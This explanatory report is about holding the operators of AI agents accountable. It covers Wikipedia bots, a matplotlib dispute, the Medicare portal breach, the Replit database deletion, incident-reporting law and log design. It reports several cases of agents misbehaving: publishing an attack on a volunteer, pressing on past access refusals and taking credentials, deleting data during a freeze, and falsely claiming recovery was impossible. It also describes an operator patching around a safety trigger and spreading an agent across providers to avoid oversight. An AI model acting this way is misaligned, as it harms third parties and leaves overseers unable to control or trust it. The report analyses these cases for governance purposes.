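Wikipedia and open-source software projects accept contributions from strangers, so they have to deal with AI agents they never chose to deploy. They try to hold the operator, meaning the person or company running the agent, accountable for what it does. This works fairly well when operators identify themselves and ask for approval first. If an operator stays anonymous, volunteers can block the agent's account and repair the damage, but they can do little to the operator.

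### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Programs called bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, mostly doing repetitive jobs. English Wikipedia's bot policy regulates them because they can edit much faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. The table lists the policy's main rules and the problem each one addresses.

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
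| A named operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must repair any damage | Nobody can usefully question or punish a program |
| The bot has its own account, clearly labelled as automated | Other editors could not tell the bot's edits from its operator's |
| The operator states exactly what the bot will do, and usually needs new approval for a new task | A bot that people trust with one job could drift into others |
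| The bot completes a short trial, and the operator reviews its edits | A mistake could spread across thousands of pages before anyone noticed |
| The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, decides whether to approve the task | Operators may be poor judges of their own programs |
| Administrators can block the bot, and many bots have a stop button for others to use | The operator may be asleep or unwilling to act |

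An operator's request to run a bot on Wikipedia is public, and any editor can ask questions or comment on the trial. Operators should already be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of task they propose, so they have a reputation to lose. They do not have to give their legal names, but the bot's page must identify their main account. The approvals group can withdraw a bot's approval but has no authority over the operator's conduct, which Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process covers.

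Operators must also answer questions about their bots promptly and politely. They should not reply from the bot's account, so anyone with a complaint deals with a person.

The strictest rule is that unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, because nobody can anticipate every exception. The policy allows such a task if the operator can show that the bot will make no false corrections, or if the community accepts a known error rate, as it may for bots that remove vandalism. An agent that writes articles makes context-dependent decisions in almost every sentence.

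### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Another editor blocked it.

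The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he told the news site 404 Media that he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction". Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised by "how upset some people got".

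The main evidence of how closely Jacobs watched the agent is *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog. According to the post, Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and Jacobs did not review the edits before they went live. This evidence is weak because an agent can be wrong about its own history. Gizmodo quotes the agent's claim that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the week in which volunteers caught it. Jacobs also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the dispute, so the blog posts may have been less spontaneous than they looked.

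Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible for the account's contributions, regardless of who or what chose them. According to the post, the agent fits no role in Wikipedia's rules because it is neither quite a bot nor quite a person. Even so, if Jacobs let the agent choose the articles and read none of them first, he delegated more than the policy allows, and delegating does not excuse him.

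Detection is a harder problem. The Wikipedian points out that older bots stood out because they edited quickly and in bulk, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. Volunteers recognised TomWikiAssist by its prose, but nobody knows how many agents that write better have gone unnoticed. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which disguise the source of internet traffic by sending it through home connections.

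One editor tried to stop TomWikiAssist by posting a string of text designed to trigger Claude's safety features. According to The Wikipedian, this worked once and then failed, and the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. Blocking the agent's account was more dependable because Wikipedia controls its own accounts.

The agent also published its operator's full name without being asked. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors from revealing one another's identities, and nobody could yet be sure the name was right. The approval process avoids this problem because the operator identifies an account in advance.

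### The ban on AI-written articles

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. The previous guideline, from November 2025, only barred people from using the models to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025).

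TomWikiAssist probably did not cause the change by itself. Editors had been debating how to protect the site from agents since mid-February, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. But agents were part of the argument. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a person using the same models.

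The guideline is easier to enforce than the bot policy in one respect, because an editor who recognises machine-written text can remove it without finding out who ran the agent. But it also excludes accurate text. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended caution in June, saying newer models invent facts less often but the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). The bot policy is still needed to establish who is responsible for an agent, because the guideline does not settle this.

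### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular open-source library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement, for a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors. The volunteers already faced a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

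The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published that attacked Shambaugh's character and accused him of prejudice. In a passage that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, Shambaugh wrote that a person who found the post would probably be confused but could ask him about it. He was less sure what another agent would make of it. Ars Technica then covered the story with invented quotations, a second falsehood about him.

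The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's post about this, copied on Longterm Wiki, reports that the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between several companies' models, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

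The operator said that the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator also reported giving it little daily guidance, not telling it to attack Shambaugh and not reading the post before it appeared. But the file that defined the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, which could make a hostile reply more likely without anyone ordering one. Outsiders cannot fully check this account because the operator is anonymous, and the operator had an obvious reason to deny that the attack was deliberate.

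The operator had set some limits carefully, but these protected the operator, and none stopped the agent from publishing claims about a stranger. The operator could plausibly say that the first post was unforeseeable, but that does not excuse the next six days. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running during that time.

### Why a community has less power than an employer

In Bovens's terms, an open community is a forum that can impose few consequences. Volunteers can ask an operator for an explanation but cannot compel one. Jacobs spoke to journalists by choice, and the anonymous operator in the matplotlib case decided what to reveal. An employer, by contrast, knows who its staff are, can discipline them, and can disconnect an agent from the systems it uses.

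Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents sat actuaries' exams, the profession would probably identify and discipline their creators, though it adds "wouldn't they?" Actuaries have a qualification to lose, whereas an operator whom Wikipedia blocks may lose only an account that took a few minutes to set up.

Even a well-known operator can leave a community to detect and undo its agents' edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (October 2026) reported edits to its wikis that it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Nobody had sought approval for them. Almost all were test edits in "sandbox" areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. The foundation also attributes millions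 of automated requests to these agents, and thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its data. The foundation, a non-profit, had to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it, and expressed concern about how much effort this took. Wikipedia's volunteers also have to help detect and undo such edits.

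Checking an agent's articles can take much longer than writing them. Suppose an agent writes one article every ten minutes, each with 20 references, and a volunteer needs two minutes to check each reference. The agent could produce 144 articles in a day, which would take 96 hours to check. The operator pays only for the writing, while volunteers do the checking, so the operator has little reason to slow down. A firm that runs an agent pays for both, although the costs may come out of different teams' budgets.

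Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source projects, requires bots to have permission before they join a channel. Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents there anyway, and that several wrote to say they thought their software was exempt. The network also assumes in its policy that a language model may take any action its software allows. This is a sensible assumption for employers too, because it directs their attention to the agent's permissions rather than its instructions.

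### Which rules could an employer adopt?

An employer could adopt most of the rules that apply before a bot starts work. The consultancy could require a written request for each task, a trial slow enough for people to read the results, and a decision by someone other than the person who wants the agent. Under Wikipedia's approach, approval to draft reports would not have covered emailing them. The practice lead would have needed to make a second request, and someone would have had to ask who read the emails before they were sent.

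The separate account is also easy to copy. The agent could send messages from an address that identifies it as automated and names the practice lead. If a client complained, she would reply herself, following Wikipedia's rule that operators should not answer through their bots.

Wikipedia cancels a bot's approval if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. A firm with confidential files should act much sooner, since an unused agent may still have a working key. On Wikipedia, only an administrator may run a bot with administrator's rights, and administrators who lose those rights normally lose them for their bots too. A firm can take the same precaution by suspending an agent when its owner leaves.

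Knowledge organisations would find it harder to adopt the ban on unsupervised decisions that depend on context, because they mostly buy agents to help with such decisions. An employer could keep the principle by requiring a person to approve the result, or by stating in writing the error rate it accepts.

Other parts of Wikipedia's system depend on its openness. Anyone can inspect an article's history, so a reader who knows the subject may notice an error that the operator and the approvals group missed. The consultancy cannot publish its drafts or let all its staff read every client's file. It could ask a few people with the right clearance to check a sample, but they would lack the range of knowledge that Wikipedia's volunteers have.

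Editors can also restore an earlier version of a damaged page, so Wikipedia can tolerate some mistakes by bots that remove vandalism. The consultancy cannot undo a leak, so it needs stricter approval for outgoing messages than Wikipedia needs for many edits.

Independence is harder to reproduce than either of these. A Wikipedia administrator who blocks a bot does not work for its operator, whereas an analyst who stops the practice lead's agent may have to ask her for a promotion next month. According to the policy, decisions by a small group on a little-read page have often caused controversy once more people heard about them, and a small firm may have nobody outside the group to object. The consultancy could have the security lead review every stop and report to the managing partner, so that the analyst does not have to defend the decision alone.

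A firm can also end up in Jacobs's position, as an operator that did not ask for approval. If the consultancy's agent had a web browser and a goal of "raising the profile of our research", it might open a Wikipedia account and add the firm's reports to articles, and volunteers would have to remove the additions. The agent's written limits should therefore bar it from posting to outside communities unless its owner has read their rules and obtained any permission they require.

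## What must happen when an agent crosses its limits?

When an agent crosses a limit, someone has to notice, stop the agent, preserve the record, tell the people affected, repair the damage, explain what happened and change the limit that failed. An organisation should decide who will do each of these before it puts the agent to work, so that nobody has to find out during an incident who may switch it off. The table shows one way the consultancy could divide these duties, based on who has the knowledge and power to carry out each one. Nobody has tested this division against other arrangements.

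| Duty | Who should hold it | What they need in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Everyone who uses the agent, with the security lead collecting reports | Automatic alerts, and an address for warnings that somebody reads every day |
| Stop | Anyone on the team can pause the agent, but only its owner or her deputy can restart it | A switch that works, and a promise that nobody will suffer for a needless pause |
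| Preserve the record | The IT team | Logs that the agent cannot alter, and authority to suspend routine deletion |
| Tell those affected | The managing partner | Contact details for clients, regulators and suppliers, and a deadline |
| Repair | The practice lead, with IT | Tested backups, and authority to withdraw a report |
| Explain | The practice lead to clients, and the managing partner to regulators | Access to the logs, and time to read them |
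| Change the limit | Whoever owns the limit, with a colleague to check the change | Authority to keep the agent off until the new limit works |

The duties overlap in practice. For example, the managing partner may have to warn a client while IT is still copying the logs.

### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

Suppose the analyst sees the agent send the email at 17:50 on a Friday, when the practice lead is on a plane. If only the practice lead can stop the agent, and it sends one message an hour, it could send 63 more before 09:00 on Monday.

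The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, advises large organisations to name an executive who is accountable for the risks of their own use of AI. It also advises boards to accept in advance that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable during urgent security repairs. Partners could similarly accept in advance that agents will sometimes be briefly unavailable, so that an analyst does not have to weigh a client's deadline against a possible leak alone.

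Stopping an agent carelessly can destroy the evidence. Restarting its machine may erase temporary files, and deleting the agent may erase its instructions. It is safer to withdraw its keys, disconnect its tools and then copy everything. IT should also copy the permission settings before correcting them. Otherwise the firm will have no proof of what the agent could open on the day of the leak.

### The Medicare portal

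In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, gives researchers aggregate health statistics. The agent was researching medical spending during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, without the safeguards the company's public models usually have. It kept going after the portal refused it access, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

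OpenAI developed and deployed the agent, so no supplier or customer shared the duty to monitor it. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The access on 18 June in the United States therefore appears as 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
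|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
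| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

#### OpenAI's part

OpenAI did not notice the access for almost eight weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company found the incident only because it was searching old test runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an attack it did not know about until a week later. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after finding the incident.

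Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

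OpenAI waited before reporting and still had to correct its account, although waiting can help avoid false alarms that waste the recipient's time and wrong accounts that mislead. Its email in September said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials, in a passage quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

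A reader can easily take "no evidence" to mean "it did not happen" and keep using a stolen password. An early notice should therefore say what the sender has not yet checked and when the next update will come. If the consultancy discovers the leak at noon, it could tell the second client by two o'clock that a passage from its file has gone to another client, that IT is still checking for other leaked passages, and that the consultancy will write again the next morning.

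#### The government's part

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. Services Australia began to validate the report after the weekend, on Monday, and took the portal offline on Tuesday evening, more than five and a half days after the email arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute, an obvious source of advice on a misbehaving agent, did not hear about it until 19 September, after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had contacted the institute.

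Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found the intrusion by itself. The portal was an old system, and the minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform. An earlier national audit had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial.

The agency also rated the incident as low impact. This was a reasonable measure of the harm, since the files contained aggregate statistics and investigators found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. But it was a poor guide to how urgently to respond, because an agent that ignores a refusal at a statistics portal might ignore one where it could do more harm. An organisation should rate the damage separately from what the incident shows about the limit. If the consultancy's agent had opened the second client's file and used nothing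 from it, the harm would have been small, but the firm would still have needed to correct the permissions that day.

Officials were worried about publicity too. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to announce anything without mutual consent. Coordinating an announcement can be sensible while a system is still open to attack, but the portal was already offline by then. An organisation that treats disclosure mainly as a matter of reputation tends to find reasons to delay it.

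#### What followed

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day on the review, which suggests that detecting an incident late can cost far more than monitoring for it.

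On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and said it would create an AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties. It has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not yet created a duty to report. The review recommended that officials consider one, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

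### When the law requires a report

European law already sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, though which law applies depends on what the agent did and who was running it.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation in charge of the personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | May 2018 |
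| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation, to the people concerned, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems, to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately after identifying a serious incident | December 2027 for the uses in Annex III |
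| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authorities | 15 days at most, ten for a death, two for the gravest disruption | In practice, with the other high-risk duties |

A "serious incident" under the AI Act leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sending an embarrassing email does not normally qualify, but a university agent's rejection of applicants because of their ethnic origin might well.

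According to Fortune (2026), developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report an incident, or two days for the most severe ones. These deadlines come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act, not from Article 55 itself. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported agents that hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

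Both laws allow for the uncertainty that Kwon described. The GDPR lets an organisation send information in phases, and the AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

#### The deadline for the consultancy's email

The GDPR's deadlines, unlike the AI Act's, would apply to the consultancy's email if the leaked passage identified people. Suppose the first client phones at nine on Monday morning to say that the report contains somebody else's material. The firm then has 72 hours, until nine on Thursday morning, to notify the authority. But if the analyst had spotted the passage at six on Friday evening and kept quiet, a regulator might well count from then, and the deadline would be six on Monday evening, nine hours after the call.

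If the firm holds the data only on the second client's behalf, it must tell that client without undue delay, and the client decides whether to notify the authority. If the passage contained no personal data, the duty to tell the second client would come from the contract and from ordinary honesty. Telling the second client may lead to a claim, but the first client already has the passage, and the firm cannot rely on that client to stay silent.

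### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It did so during a "code freeze", when he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent then told him he could not recover the data, but he tried anyway and restored it.

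Lemkin complained that he had set a clear limit and the agent had broken it. He added that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company would automatically separate live databases from the ones users experiment on, and that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

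The two accounts are consistent. Lemkin's limit existed only in his instructions, and Masad accepted that the platform should have had its own. Lemkin could have let the agent work on a copy of the data, but Replit sold its product to people who do not employ engineers, so it could hardly expect them to think of this. A consultancy with an IT team would have less excuse for not using a copy.

Repair was possible because a backup existed, although the agent either did not know about it or was wrong about it. An organisation should practise restoring its data before an incident and should never rely on an agent's claim that recovery has failed. A backup would not help with the consultancy's leak. The best the firm could do is ask the first client to delete the report and confirm the deletion in writing, then send a corrected version to everyone who received the false source.

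### What a log must hold

An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, as Lemkin found when he restored the data. An investigator needs a log that the agent did not write, with enough detail to connect each action to the people who made it possible. The entries below show such a log for the consultancy's email.

| What to record | Entry for the email | Question it helps to answer |
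|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The analyst's exact words, and any standing instructions to the agent | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Authorising person | The analyst for the report, and nobody for emailing clients | Who had allowed it? |
| Permissions | Every client's folder, and the mail tool | What could the agent do that day? |
| Action | Opened the second client's file at 14:06, and sent the email at 15:31 | What did it do, and when? |
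| Approval | None required | Did a person consent, and what did she see first? |
| Handoffs | None recorded | Who took over responsibility, and what did they know? |

When an email needs no approval, the log has to record "none required", because a blank field could also mean that somebody approved the email and the system failed to save the approval. The log should also record the agent's permissions at the time, since they may have changed since then. An approval entry should include the version of the draft that the person approved, because the approval does not cover changes the agent made after the person read it.

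#### The missing handoff

Suppose the practice lead and the IT team both kept good records. The practice lead has her request for "a research agent with access to client files" and IT's reply that the agent was ready. IT has the same request and a list of the settings it applied.

After the leak, the practice lead says she asked IT for an agent because they understand security, and they told her it was ready to use. IT says it supplied what she requested, and that she knew the clients and chose how to use it. Both accounts are true, and each team has paperwork that clears it. But neither team recorded whether IT had told her that the agent could open every folder and send email without approval, or whether she had accepted this.

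A short handoff record would have settled who had to answer for the leak. IT could have written, "This agent can open all client folders and email clients without approval. Do you accept it on these terms?" If the practice lead had agreed, she would have to explain why. If IT had wrongly written "one client's folder only", IT would have to explain the error. If she had never replied, IT should not have switched the agent on. She might also have read the question and said no, which would have prevented the leak.

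When an agent marks a draft "ready for review", the log should name the person who received it and show whether they opened it. A notice to a shared channel does not assign the draft to anyone. If one agent passes a task to another, the log should keep the name of the person who started the task.

#### Logs that fail, and logs that nobody may see

A log can stop working without anyone noticing. OpenAI reported that after a software migration in November 2025, part of its developer platform dropped events from customers' audit logs. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alert for a drop in log entries. It learned of the problem from customers in February 2026. The consultancy could guard against this by having its agent open a dummy file every morning and checking that the log records it.

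People who demand an explanation may also want to read the log. In September 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar told OpenAI that its response about earlier incidents was insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had requested. Casar (2026) had reason to object, because nobody outside a company can check its summary of a log without seeing the log itself. But the consultancy could not give its log to the first client, since the log would contain still more of the second client's file. It could instead let an outsider whom both clients trust read the log and report on it.

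### Blame-free review or individual sanctions?

People are more likely to report a mistake if they don't expect punishment for it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run in the United States since 1976, relies on this. Pilots and others send confidential reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected. The system has collected a great many reports, but it is hard to tell how many accidents it has prevented, because no comparable country flew the same aircraft without it.

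Agents strengthen the case for protecting people who report incidents, because often only the person or company running an agent knows what it did, as in the Medicare case. If the analyst expects to lose her job over the leak, she can keep quiet and hope that the client does not read page 40. Reviewers who look for a culprit are also likely to blame her and look no further.

The objection is that some people know what they are risking. A practice lead who has been warned by the security lead and still switches off an approval checkpoint to meet a deadline has not made an honest mistake. If the firm treats this as a learning opportunity, the next practice lead will do the same. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), makes a similar argument about developers. He thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to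 work and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

The Australian review recommends considering protection for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. It also recommends considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps and whose model then does harm. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

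Protection and penalties can work together if the protection depends on prompt and honest reporting and does not cover recklessness. OpenAI's conduct gives some support to a penalty for lateness in particular, because the company came forward without any promise of protection but, with no deadline, took 29 days. However, too harsh a penalty for the incident itself would give the next company a reason not to search its old test runs.

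The consultancy could adopt a similar rule that anyone who reports an agent's error within a day, including their own part in it, will not be disciplined for an honest mistake. The rule would not protect people who hide an incident, alter a log or knowingly bypass a limit. In borderline cases, the firm can ask whether another competent person with the same information, workload and deadline would probably have done the same. If so, it should change the work instead of punishing the person. The firm should not promise to keep the review secret, because a court or regulator may be able to demand it.

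Neither the managing partner nor the practice lead should run the review, because it has to examine their own decisions. A partner from another practice could do it, with the power to read every log and question both of them. She should also watch IT rerun the original task, with a test passage planted in another client's folder, before the practice lead restarts the agent.
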